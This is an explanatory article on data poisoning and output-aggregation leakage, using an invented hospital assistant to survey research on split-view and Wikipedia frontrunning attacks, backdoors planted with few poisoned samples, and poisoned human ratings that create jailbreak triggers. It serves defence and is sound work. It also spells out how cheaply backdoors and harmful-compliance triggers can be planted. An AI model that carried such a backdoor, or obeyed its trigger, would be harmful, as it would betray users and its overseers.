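# Reducing data poisoning and the leakage of sensitive information through accumulated outputs in deployed machine-learning systems

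## What a deployed model takes in and what it gives out

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than rules written by a programmer. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the output fits the examples. The model is deployed once an organisation puts it to work for real users. From then on, it takes in text from many people and produces answers and statistics.

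In data poisoning, someone places text among the training examples to change how the model behaves. Outputs carry an aggregation risk, because someone who collects enough of them may piece together a fact that no single output contains. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) sorts attacks along similar lines, with one class that runs from data to model and another that runs from model to data. It also cites work in which poisoning made a model more vulnerable to membership inference, working out whether a given record was in the training data. A team that guards against only one of these risks can therefore become more exposed to the other.

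OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes a list of the ten main risks for applications of large language models (LLMs), which produce text. The 2026 edition ranks disclosure of sensitive information second and also includes data and model poisoning, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The disclosure category covers more than aggregation risk. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) explains that the ranking comes from practitioners and does not simply follow the number of incidents.

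### An invented example

In this example, which is invented along with its figures, a hospital group wants an assistant that answers questions from staff and patients. Its engineers download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the parameters for anyone to copy and alter. They train it further on 50,000 staff-written questions and answers, and connect it to 200,000 documents: treatment guidelines, internal policies, suppliers' leaflets and correspondence about patients. Every month, the engineers retrain the model on users' ratings of its answers, and the group publishes usage statistics, such as the number of questions per hospital and topic.

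### From pretraining to published statistics

The hospital has no part in the first stage, pretraining. The developer of the open-weight model trains it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text, much of it from the public internet. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens to make the best use of its computing power. Nobody can read that much text before training. Often no single organisation holds it, because a dataset may be a list of web addresses. Someone who buys one of the listed domains can replace the content there. Few developers publish details of their sources, so the hospital cannot check them either.

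Downloading a model opens another route for attack, because whoever supplies the file may have altered the parameters directly. Vassilev and colleagues call this model poisoning. They cite research in which a backdoor in a pretrained model survived later training by the people who had downloaded it. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger, which may be a word, a phrase, a style or a circumstance.

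The next stage is fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, here the 50,000 staff-written examples. Employees copy from leaflets and websites, so some of the text in these examples was written by outsiders.

User feedback enters by a similar route. In a common method, people compare or rate answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training makes the main model more likely to give answers that the second model scores highly. Developers may deliberately collect these judgements from many people. The hospital collects them from whoever uses the assistant, so anyone who can rate an answer can contribute to next month's training data.

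Retrieval involves no training, so the model's parameters don't change. For each question, software searches the document collection, called the retrieval store, and adds the most relevant passages to it. The model then composes its answer from both the question and the passages. The weakness is that the model receives documents and instructions in one stream, so a sentence in a supplier's leaflet can act as a command.

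An answer can contain material from the model's parameters, the retrieved documents or earlier turns of the conversation. It goes to one user, who may keep it, forward it or ask another question. Usage statistics go to everyone at once, and the hospital cannot recall them after others copy them.

In the table below, outsiders are people who do not work for the hospital group. A malicious employee could do everything an outsider can, and more.

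| Stage | Where outsiders can write | Where outsiders can read |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages that the developer collects; the model file, for whoever supplies it | The published parameters |
| Fine-tuning | Text that staff copy into their examples | Nothing directly, though traces can surface in answers |
| Monthly retraining | Ratings from patients | Nothing directly, though traces can surface in answers |
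| Retrieval store | Leaflets, letters and other documents that arrive from outside | Passages that reach patients through answers |
| Answers | The wording of a patient's question | Every answer to that patient |
| Usage statistics | The counts, slightly, since each question adds to one | Everything published |

### Data poisoning and what resembles it

Data poisoning means planting or altering training examples so that a model trained on them behaves as the attacker wants. Each such example or document is called a poisoned sample. The attacker may want to damage the model generally, make it give a wrong answer on one subject, or create a backdoor.

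Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over the training process, but they list three documented cases. Users of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, poisoned it through conversation in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to corrupt Google's spam filter. On VirusTotal, a service that classifies suspect files, someone submitted near-identical samples of one family of ransomware so that the system would misclassify it. All three systems kept learning from outsiders' material after release, as the hospital's assistant does through its ratings. Three cases are too few to estimate how often poisoning succeeds, and the list would omit any poisoning that nobody noticed.

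Data poisoning requires an adversary. A nurse who mistypes a dose in a training example has made an accidental error, though the assistant may repeat it and the patient may come to the same harm. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, where they treat confident falsehoods, which noisy or biased data can cause, as mainly a problem of reliability rather than security. The distinction matters to whoever checks the data, because accidental errors occur regardless of the checks, and a random sample will contain them in rough proportion to how common they are. An attacker can choose examples that look sound and aim them all at one question, so a random sample of the 50,000 examples may well contain none of them.

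Manipulated inputs at the time of use also produce wrong or harmful output, but they don't change the model's parameters. The attacker words a question or alters an image so that the finished model fails on it. Wang and Luan place jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safety restrictions, in the same data-to-model class as poisoning. However, a jailbreak affects the conversation in which someone uses it, while poisoning affects every later user until someone retrains or replaces the model. A backdoor requires access at both stages, to add poisoned samples during training and to put the trigger in an input afterwards.

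Sources differ on whether planting a document in the retrieval store counts as data poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues call it knowledge base poisoning but classify it as an attack through the model's inputs. The definition in OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* covers the manipulation of embedding data as well as training data. (Embedding turns text into numerical vectors, which retrieval software can use to find related passages.) The narrower sense, which limits poisoning to training data, is more useful when something has gone wrong, because deleting a planted document removes its direct effect, while deleting a poisoned sample after training does not. At the hospital, however, if users give high ratings to answers that rest on a planted document, the monthly retraining can carry its content into the parameters, where deleting the document no longer removes it.

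Database theft is a separate problem. A thief who copies the 50,000 examples from the hospital's servers has stolen confidential data, but the model behaves exactly as before. If the same intruder changes 50 of the examples before the next training run, that is poisoning, regardless of how they got in. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the underlying platform to traditional cybersecurity. They also point out that a model can leak its training data through its outputs even if encryption protected that data throughout training, so securing the database is necessary but not sufficient.

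### Aggregation risk and the single answer that tells too much

Aggregation risk is the risk that outputs which are harmless on their own reveal sensitive information when combined. The idea is older than language models and comes from the handling of government secrets. NIST's *data aggregation*, an entry taken from a US national security glossary, describes a compilation of data, from one source or many, that may be more sensitive than its parts. The compilation may deserve a higher classification, identify people in anonymous data or help an adversary. IADC Lexicon's *Data Aggregation* reproduces an older definition, which adds that the person who combines the pieces never had permission to see the whole.

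Suppose a staff member asks the hospital's assistant why a ward has new visiting rules, and learns that the ward has had a tuberculosis case since Tuesday. The staff member then asks about cover for a shift, and learns that a certain nurse on that ward has been away since Tuesday. Together, the answers suggest that the nurse has tuberculosis, and that suggestion can hurt the nurse even if it is false. A filter that examines each answer separately has a chance of stopping one that quotes a letter from the nurse's doctor, because that answer discloses the diagnosis directly. The same filter could pass both of the earlier answers, because neither contains the nurse's diagnosis.

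Permissions have the same gap. The questioner may have been entitled to each answer, and a log of access would show nothing improper.

Published totals can also expose personal data, although many people assume that a total hides the individuals in it. Vassilev and colleagues describe data reconstruction attacks, which recover one person's data from released aggregate information. The US Census Bureau studied this risk in its own data on a large scale, and the results led it to change how it released the 2020 census. The hospital's monthly counts are a much smaller release, but they are aggregates too, and each month adds another set. In *Mosaic effect*, the Centre for Humanitarian Data uses the term for what happens when information of limited use becomes significant in combination with other information. It warns that anonymous data may become open to re-identification as more related datasets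 appear. The hospital doesn't control what other organisations publish, so a table that was safe in January can become unsafe in June if a reader can combine it with newly published data.

### How to read a claim that a risk has fallen

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the attacker's intended result. If a tester puts a trigger into 200 questions and gets the planted behaviour 150 times, the rate is 75%. The rate is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as an attempt, which can be one question or an entire training run. It also needs a baseline, because if a clean model gives the same wrong answer to 10% of those questions, the poison accounts only for the excess over 10%. Leak tests need a baseline too. If half the test records were in the training data, an attacker can identify which ones were with 50% accuracy by guessing alone.

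A detector also has a false positive rate, the share of clean samples or clean models that it wrongly flags. Even a low rate can create a lot of work. Suppose 50 of the hospital's 50,000 fine-tuning examples are poisoned, and a detector with a 1% false positive rate catches 45 of them. It also flags about 500 of the 49,950 clean examples, so staff must review about 545 examples, of which roughly one in twelve is poisoned. The five poisoned examples it missed remain in the data, and whether they are enough to do harm depends on the attack.

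Both rates hold only for the attacks, data and model tested. If a defence cuts the attack success rate from 75% to 3%, someone who knows how the defence works may still design an attack that restores most of the original rate. Vassilev and colleagues contrast this with cryptography, where designers can often prove a scheme secure under stated conditions. No such proofs exist for the machine-learning algorithms in wide use, and people adopt most defences because they appear to work. New defences often look powerful and then fail against attacks that their designers did not foresee, so Vassilev and colleagues want researchers to try to break their own proposals. A reported reduction deserves more trust when the testers knew how the defence worked and designed their attacks to defeat it.

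A proven bound is a mathematical limit that holds for every attack within its assumptions, including attacks not yet invented. The main example on the output side is differential privacy, which limits how much one person's or record's data can change the distribution of a system's outputs. This limit implies a ceiling on the success of membership inference. Some defences against poisoning also have proofs. The assumptions need as much attention as the proof. A guarantee against a limited number of poisoned samples may no longer hold once the attacker exceeds that number, and a limit per record can leave a patient with forty records much less protected than a patient with one. The ceiling on membership inference can also be so high that it rules out very little, in which case the hospital learns more about its actual exposure from a careful measurement.

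## Finding and closing the places where outsiders can alter training data

An attacker who wants to poison a model must first get material into the data it learns from. A team can look for the ways in by listing every source of that data, counting a downloaded model as a source, and answering three questions about each one:

1. Who can write to it, including people whose text somebody else copies in?
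2. When does the team or its supplier copy it?
3. Can anyone verify that the copy matches the version a person reviewed?

A web page that was sound when someone reviewed it may have changed by the time software downloads it for training. If a page is wrong for only ten minutes, any copy made during that time stays wrong. Most earlier research had assumed that the attacker could already change the training data and had studied the effects. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) gave the first practical demonstration of how an outsider could exploit these gaps to alter datasets collected from the web.

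### Split-view poisoning: buying expired domains

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses paired with captions, and anyone who wants to train on one has to download the images. Maintainers don't distribute the images themselves because of storage costs, copyright and privacy. (The images listed in LAION-5B, which has five billion entries, take up several hundred terabytes.) The images at those addresses can change after the list is published. In split-view poisoning, an attacker changes an image after the maintainer has indexed it, so that later users download a different image from the one indexed.

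An outsider can alter training data hosted on a website without breaking into it, because anyone can register the site's domain name once its owner stops paying for it. Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten image datasets in May and August 2022. They counted a domain as available if every lookup failed and a registrar listed the name for sale. They ranked the available domains by the number of images each hosted per dollar.

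At 2023 prices, 60 dollars would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M for a year, which for LAION-400M is about 40,000 images. According to the paper's main text, 1,000 dollars would have bought control of 0.02% to 0.79% of each of the ten datasets. The paper's revised table covers thirteen datasets and gives somewhat lower figures, from at least 0.01% to at least 0.61%. Older datasets tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed. But even on the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than 1,000 dollars, because some of the domains had expired during the nearly one year it took to collect the dataset.

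To test whether people still downloaded the datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests, returning an error message instead of an image. They counted a download only if a single IP address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on those domains, including some from each domain, and if at least half of its requests were for that dataset. More than 800 downloads met these conditions in six months, and an attacker who owned the domains could have poisoned all of them. The true number may be higher, since the method misses anyone who splits a download across several IP addresses.

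The researchers also tested whether the poison would work by replacing 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M (0.00025% of the dataset) and training an image-recognition model on the result. Since an attacker who buys a domain cannot change the captions, they chose images whose existing captions suited their purpose and whose domains cost $1,000 in total. The model gave a chosen image the intended wrong label in 60% of attempts. Attempts to make a safety filter treat a harmless image as unsafe succeeded more than 90% of the time. The mislabelling test used only ten target labels, so the 60% is a rough figure, but it shows that an attacker can poison a model by controlling only the images.

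### Frontrunning: editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

Wikipedia forbids automated crawling of its live site and publishes downloadable snapshots instead. Its editors undo most vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random time is unlikely to reach a training dataset. But an attacker can edit a page just before it is copied for a snapshot, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning. The edit then stays in that snapshot even if an editor soon removes it from the live page.

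The attacker has to predict when the snapshot software will reach a particular article. At the time of the research, Wikipedia made its English snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several processes worked through the articles in numerical order, taking nearly a day in total and moving at about the same pace each time. A process that reached an article nine hours into one snapshot would probably reach it about nine hours into the next, and Wikipedia published the start times. Predictions were mostly right to within about 30 minutes. The exact time of the previous copy was also uncertain by about 30 minutes, so the attacker could expect to be within an hour.

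An attacker who wants a malicious edit to appear in a Wikipedia snapshot has to make it shortly before the software copies the article, because a later edit misses the snapshot and an earlier one may be reverted first. From 18 months of Wikipedia's edit history, Carlini and colleagues estimated that about 32% of reversions take more than an hour, and that an attacker with the best timing could get malicious edits into at most 6.5% of English articles. They made no edits to test this. Their assumptions about timing were cautious, but they left out limits on how fast one user can edit and blocks on abusive accounts, so an attack across the whole encyclopedia would probably achieve far less. An attacker targeting a single article has a better chance, because they can restore the edit each time an editor removes it.

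Wikipedia editions in other languages can be easier targets than the English one. Of 35 examined, 22 were more exposed, with estimates of up to 25.3%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes the timing more predictable. Multilingual models also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia than English ones do.

### Hashes, random order and delay

A cryptographic hash is a short code that software computes from a file. Changing a single pixel of an image produces a different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same code. If a maintainer publishes a hash with each web address, the downloader can recompute it and discard any image that doesn't match. This prevents split-view poisoning as long as the hash came from the original image and the downloader checks it.

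People have often downloaded datasets without checking the hashes. Two of the older datasets, FaceScrub and PubFig, already had hashes when Carlini and colleagues began their work, but the researchers found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset verified them. The maintainers of LAION-5B published hashes of the addresses and captions, which do not protect the images.

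Hash checks also reject images with harmless changes. Websites often resize, crop or re-encode their images, which changes the hash. Of the 3.3 million images in a dataset called CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes and would have passed the check. A perceptual hash, which is designed to stay the same after small visual changes, would keep more of the images, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image with the same perceptual hash as the original.

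No kind of hash helps if the image was already malicious when the maintainer indexed it, because the check only confirms that the image hasn't changed since.

Carlini and colleagues suggested copying Wikipedia articles in random order, so that an attacker would not know when to make an edit and the edit would have to survive for much longer. If editors take 2.5 hours on average to notice vandalism and copying takes 24 hours, this would protect about 1 − 2.5/24, or roughly 90%, of articles. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot back and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. With a delay of one day instead of five minutes, editors would catch 90% of malicious edits instead of 50%.

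These measures depend on someone noticing the edit, so they offer less protection for obscure articles and for languages with few moderators. An attacker with several accounts can also keep restoring the edit, and a subtle change that looks reasonable to a human reader may never be noticed.

By the 2024 version of the paper, six datasets had adopted the recommended hashes: CC3M, CC12M, LAION-400M and three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers had also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the tool that made about three-quarters of the requests to their domains. But three large datasets released in 2023, after the first version of the paper, had no cryptographic hashes. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with American, Australian, British and New Zealand partners, still lists LAION-2B as vulnerable to split-view poisoning, although its English and multilingual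 versions were among the six. A dataset with published hashes can still be vulnerable because the hashes protect only those who check them. According to the same guidance, Wikipedia's snapshots still happen at known times.

A general web crawl is harder to protect because there is no reviewed original to compare it with and no editor to review changes. The NSA suggests accepting information only when it appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to control many of them. It recommends that organisations without the resources to check such data avoid it until better safeguards exist.

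### Signatures and provenance records

An intruder who replaces a file may also be able to replace its published hash. A digital signature makes this harder. The signer uses a secret key to produce a code for the file, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed the file and that it hasn't changed since. Signatures can also make it difficult to falsify data's provenance, a verifiable record of where the data came from and who changed it.

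NSA recommends that an organisation sign each dataset when it arrives, and that whoever changes it later sign the new version. The organisation would keep the history in a signed ledger that people can add to but not rewrite, with permanent changes stored as new entries. It would also verify the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, NSA advises abandoning the run and auditing the whole database. The agencies acknowledge some tension between keeping a permanent record and needing to delete old material. A hospital has more reason than most to plan for this, because its data may include patients' information.

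Provenance records show where a training example came from, but the example may still be false or malicious. The records are often most useful after someone discovers a bad source, because the team can use them to find everything that came from it, including edited copies.

### Contractors, customer uploads and downloaded models

Organisations often pay contractors to write or label training examples. A contractor can attach a wrong label to a genuine example, which the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues (2025) describes as an effective way to change a model's answers on chosen inputs. A customer who uploads documents usually controls the content but not the label. Submitters in the VirusTotal incident were in a similar position, since anyone could submit a file but antivirus software and other outside methods supplied the labels. Attacks under this restriction, known as clean-label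 attacks, typically need more poisoned samples but are more realistic.

Contractor labels and customer uploads need different checks. A team can give the same examples to two contractors who don't know about each other and compare their labels, or mix in examples whose correct labels it already knows. Signed batches identify the contractor responsible for each label, but they don't stop someone with a valid key from submitting bad work. It is safest to keep customer uploads out of training unless someone has decided to include them. A team that includes them should record which account each upload came from and limit how many any one account can contribute, although the limit does little if one person can open a hundred accounts.

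A downloaded model is shaped by all of its earlier training, including any on poisoned data. A hash or signature can show that the file is the one its developer released, which protects against tampering on the download site, but it can't show that the training data was clean. NSA advises asking the developer to describe the data's sources and certify that it contained nothing known to be compromised. That certification covers only what the developer knows, and the agencies themselves describe filtering web-scale data as a best-effort exercise.

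The supplier's code and working methods matter too. NIST cites research in which an attacker poisoned a model by manipulating the random choices made during training, without changing any examples. In other research, the attacker changed the model's structure, which is a particular concern for organisations that outsource training. NIST considers protection against a supplier who controls the training code an unsolved problem. The available precautions are mostly indirect, such as choosing a supplier with a good reputation to protect and testing the model before using it.

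### What official guidance and the law require

The American guidance is voluntary. In *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, encourages federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the NSA document but does not require them to follow it. NIST also describes its taxonomy as voluntary. NIST calls poisoning aimed at specific answers notoriously difficult to defend against, and suggests access controls, data checks and ways to verify provenance and integrity to reduce some of the risk.

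The European Commission's *Article 15* page sets out a duty in the European Union's AI Act for high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour. This duty does not apply yet. Where appropriate, it will require measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on training data and pre-trained components, so it covers both the hospital's own examples and the model it downloads. The article doesn't prescribe hashes, signatures or any particular record. An inventory of sources is a sensible start, but having one doesn't guarantee compliance.

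An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these obligations. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The obligations now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products, including medical devices (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The previous date for stand-alone systems was 2 August 2026, according to a National Law Review article that also warns companies not to treat the delay as a general pause in regulation.

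Whether the hospital's assistant counts as high-risk depends on its intended use. An assistant that recommends treatment is much more likely to fall under the rules for medical devices than one that only explains visiting hours. The hospital can overlook this distinction if it starts with an assistant that explains visiting hours and later lets it answer questions about doses.

### Documented cases

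A case is confirmed poisoning only if a model learned from planted data and its behaviour changed as a result. Of the three incidents NIST listed in March 2025, Microsoft's chatbot Tay fits this definition most clearly. NIST does not report how far the attempts on Gmail's spam filter succeeded or how large the effect on VirusTotal's classifier was.

Carlini and colleagues looked for existing split-view poisoning by searching for domains that had changed hands and now served different images from those in the original dataset. In CC3M, they found one such domain among those that hosted more than ten images. Its new owner, a domain speculator, returned an advertisement for every image request. In LAION-400M, about 183 million images had changed by August 2022. They inspected a few thousand of the affected domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found none that appeared malicious.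 With so many harmless changes, though, they could easily have missed a small attack outside the sample.

NIST's list includes no confirmed case of an outsider poisoning a large language model through its pretraining data, and this search found none. This is only weak evidence that such attacks were rare, because outsiders cannot search most developers' data.

Manipulated search results can look much like poisoning. An assistant that searches the web may repeat a false claim soon after someone posts it, even though the model has learned nothing. A simple test is to turn off search and ask the question again several times. If the false claim disappears, search was the likely source. If it remains, the model may have learned it in training, but that doesn't show that anyone planted it, since the web contains plenty of sincere mistakes.

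Attempts to fool a finished model also belong in a separate count. NIST reports that the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to deceive its checks in the second half of 2020, some by people wearing masks or showing images of someone else.

### The hospital's inventory

Suppose the hospital group has also hired a contractor to correct the wording of its 50,000 training examples. Its inventory might look like this:

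| Source | Who can write to it | When it enters | How to verify the copy | What verification misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | The developer, the download site and the owners of pages in the training data | At download | Check the developer's signature or hash | Poison that was there at release |
| Training examples | Staff, and authors of the material they copy | When staff submit them | Keep the author's name and a copy of each outside source | A source that was wrong from the start |
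| Contractor's corrections | The contractor's employees | At delivery | Check signed batches against the originals | A harmful change that looks like a correction |
| Retrieval store | Suppliers and other outside correspondents | On arrival | Confirm the sender and keep the original file | False content from a genuine sender |
| User ratings | Anyone who can use the assistant | At monthly retraining | Record the account behind each rating | A genuine user who rates dishonestly |

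The retrieval store is on the list because its content can reach the monthly retraining through users' ratings.

Suppose the inventory shows that 3,000 of the examples contain text from outside websites whose addresses nobody recorded. The hospital can't verify these examples against their sources, but its staff could compare them with the group's own treatment guidelines, starting with the examples that mention drugs or doses, and remove any they can't confirm. The hospital could instead remove all 3,000, which would eliminate 6% of its training examples but may take less work than checking them.

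The hospital can also create its own split-view problem if a pharmacist approves a web page in January and an engineer's script downloads it in March, after the page has changed. To avoid this, the hospital should save the text when the pharmacist reviews it and train on the saved copy. It can then sign the finished set of examples and verify the signature before each monthly run.

The open-weight model remains the largest gap, because the hospital can confirm only that it has the right file.

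## Kinds of poisoning attack and how much data each needs

How much training data an attacker must control depends on what they want the model to do. Researchers have usually stated this amount as a share of the data, such as 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, argue that the number of poisoned samples matters more than the share. If they are right, training a model on twenty times as much text does not make it harder to poison.

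### Four goals

*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) calls an attack indiscriminate if it affects a model's predictions on many inputs, and targeted if it affects only predictions on inputs the attacker chose. Someone making a targeted attack on a language model may want to cause one particular error, plant a backdoor, or instill a false belief or preference.

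The simplest way to lower a model's overall accuracy is to mislabel its training examples. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) tested this on two sets of small greyscale images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. They randomly mislabelled 5%, 10% or 20% of the 8,000 training images in each set, then trained three simple classifiers. With 20% of the digit labels wrong, logistic regression's accuracy fell from 90% to 83%. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, always lost less than one percentage point. The attack took hundreds of wrong labels, and an ordinary accuracy test revealed the damage.

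An attacker can need far fewer samples to cause one chosen error. Souly and colleagues cite Wan and colleagues (2023), who made the language model T5 treat a chosen word or phrase as negative with as few as 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples. A supplier might use such an attack to make the hospital's assistant disparage a rival's wound dressing.

A backdoor stays hidden until someone uses its trigger. Khan and Abusaqer planted one in the same classifiers by adding a small white square to some training images and labelling all of those images as one class. With 5% of the images poisoned, the classifiers predicted that class for at least 96% of images with the square. Accuracy on unmarked images barely changed at that level, so the test that revealed the wrong labels would have missed the backdoor.

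An attack that plants a false belief or preference needs no trigger and can affect anyone who asks about the subject. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) chose 50 pairs of products and 50 factual comparisons, such as which of two rivers is longer. They added conversations to the pretraining data in which an assistant always preferred one product or gave the false answer. The resulting models favoured the planted answers even when questions were worded in ways that the researchers had kept out of training. Companies have a financial motive for this kind of attack.

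### Samples that look wrong and samples that look right

Anyone who checks a picture of a shoe labelled "shirt" can see that the label is wrong. In a clean-label attack, the label would satisfy a reviewer, and the attacker manipulates the content instead, for instance by slightly altering the picture. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues describe a trade-off between effectiveness and detectability, and argue that an attacker can make up for weaker but less conspicuous samples by planting more of them. Planting more may take little extra effort. In an industrial system, for example, many sensors of the same make may share a weakness, so an attacker who can compromise one can compromise the rest.

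Pretraining documents have no labels, so a reviewer can only judge whether the text looks normal. A filter that flags improbable text may catch gibberish. But a conversation that recommends one printer over another reads like an ordinary opinion, and Zhang and colleagues expect most filters to miss such documents.

Reading each example carefully can still give the wrong impression of what a model will learn from a dataset. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on small poisoned sets that failed to create a backdoor. When they mixed the same poisoned examples with clean ones that used the same task and format, the backdoor became reliable. If every example contains both the trigger and the bad behaviour, nothing in the data links the behaviour to the trigger rather than to the task in general. Clean examples provide that link by showing the task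 without either. A hospital that tries to dilute a few suspected bad examples with good ones could therefore make the problem worse.

### The 250-document experiment

Souly and colleagues ran what they describe as the largest pretraining poisoning experiments up to that time. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data and trained three models with each number of poisoned documents, for a total of 72 models.

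The planted behaviour was a denial-of-service backdoor, in which the model produces gibberish after the trigger and writes normally otherwise. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The researchers compared the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger on 300 test prompts. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and a value of 100 means roughly that a model gave the average token a 1% chance of coming next. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

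The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, and with 250 the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. Training the larger model on over 20 times as much clean text did not visibly protect it.

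The researchers also tested a trigger that made the model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a copy saved halfway through. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5% and again found that the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen.

The researchers offer a tentative explanation. Training software processes examples in batches and, after each batch, changes the model's parameters slightly to reduce its error. Each such change is called a gradient step. When the researchers packed more poisoned samples into each batch, the model needed more of them in total to learn the backdoor. They suggest that it has to take a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data. Fifty poisoned samples provide only one such step if they are all in one batch, but fifty if each is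 in a different batch. If the clean batches in between undo little of each step, the amount of clean data would hardly matter. The researchers leave this hypothesis for others to test. If it is true, an attacker whose documents are scattered across the web would benefit, because few of them would land in the same batch.

### Poisoned examples in fine-tuning

The number of samples also mattered most when Souly and colleagues poisoned fine-tuning data. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned samples the attack needed. They fitted a formula to the results:

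attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the total number of training examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. According to the formula, an attacker who wants an 80% success rate needs about 30 poisoned examples in a training set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. If success depended only on the share of examples that are poisoned, the larger set would require 3,000.

If the formula held for the hospital's 50,000 examples, an attack with 50 of them poisoned would have a success rate over 80%. After the detector in the earlier example removed 45 of the poisoned examples, the remaining five would give a rate below 1%. But the hospital should not treat five as a safe number. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit their data equally well. An attack aimed at one dose of one drug could also need a different number of samples.

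The researchers repeated the work on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The attack that made the model switch from English to German succeeded more than 80% of the time with 50 to 90 poisoned samples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Making the model comply with harmful requests took more poisoned samples than it had with Llama. The researchers could not determine why, because OpenAI does not publish the details of how the service trains models.

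The number of poisoned samples needed also depends on training settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each gradient step. On the 1,000-example dataset, raising GPT-3.5 Turbo's learning-rate setting from 1 to 16 cut the number needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. The number is "near-constant" in that it changes little as clean data grows, but it may differ between teams that train differently.

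### From a percentage to a number of documents

An attack with 250 documents worked on both the 600-million-parameter model and the 13-billion-parameter model. If the required share of the training data were constant, the larger model would have needed about 5,400 documents, more than 20 times the number that worked. Estimates based on a constant share would be even further off for larger datasets. A bigger web crawl also gives the attacker more places to plant the same 250 documents.

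A developer therefore can't dismiss suspicious material just because it makes up a tiny percentage of the data. Knowing that a filter removes most poison isn't enough either. If a filter removes 60% of an attacker's 250 documents, 100 remain, which was too few for the attack to work in the experiment. But an attacker who expects this can plant 625 documents and still get 250 through.

The evidence covers a narrow set of behaviours. Producing gibberish and changing language are simple, and Souly and colleagues say that more complex behaviours may need more data. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, compared with 70 billion for the largest Llama 2 model. They also did not test whether the backdoors would survive realistic post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Their experiment shows that 250 documents can create a backdoor during pretraining,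 but not that an attacker could use it against a finished product.

### Poisoned ratings

An attack's success seems to depend more on the share of the data that is poisoned when the attacker can only rate answers. The hospital's monthly retraining resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a separate reward model learns people's preferences and scores the main model's new answers. A dishonest rater can influence these scores but can't write the answers that the main model learns from.

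Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a rater who adds a trigger to harmful requests and marks the more harmful answer as better, so that the trigger would produce harmful answers on any subject. Poisoning 0.5% of the ratings, or 212 conversations, was enough to corrupt the reward model. On requests containing the trigger, the 7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the safer answer in about 43% of cases, down from 73%. Its accuracy on requests without the trigger stayed normal.

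Passing the backdoor on to the main model was much harder. It appeared in both the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter main models only when the attacker had poisoned about 5% of the ratings, roughly 2,100 conversations. An attack confined to requests about murder worked with 3% of the ratings poisoned but carried over poorly to other subjects.

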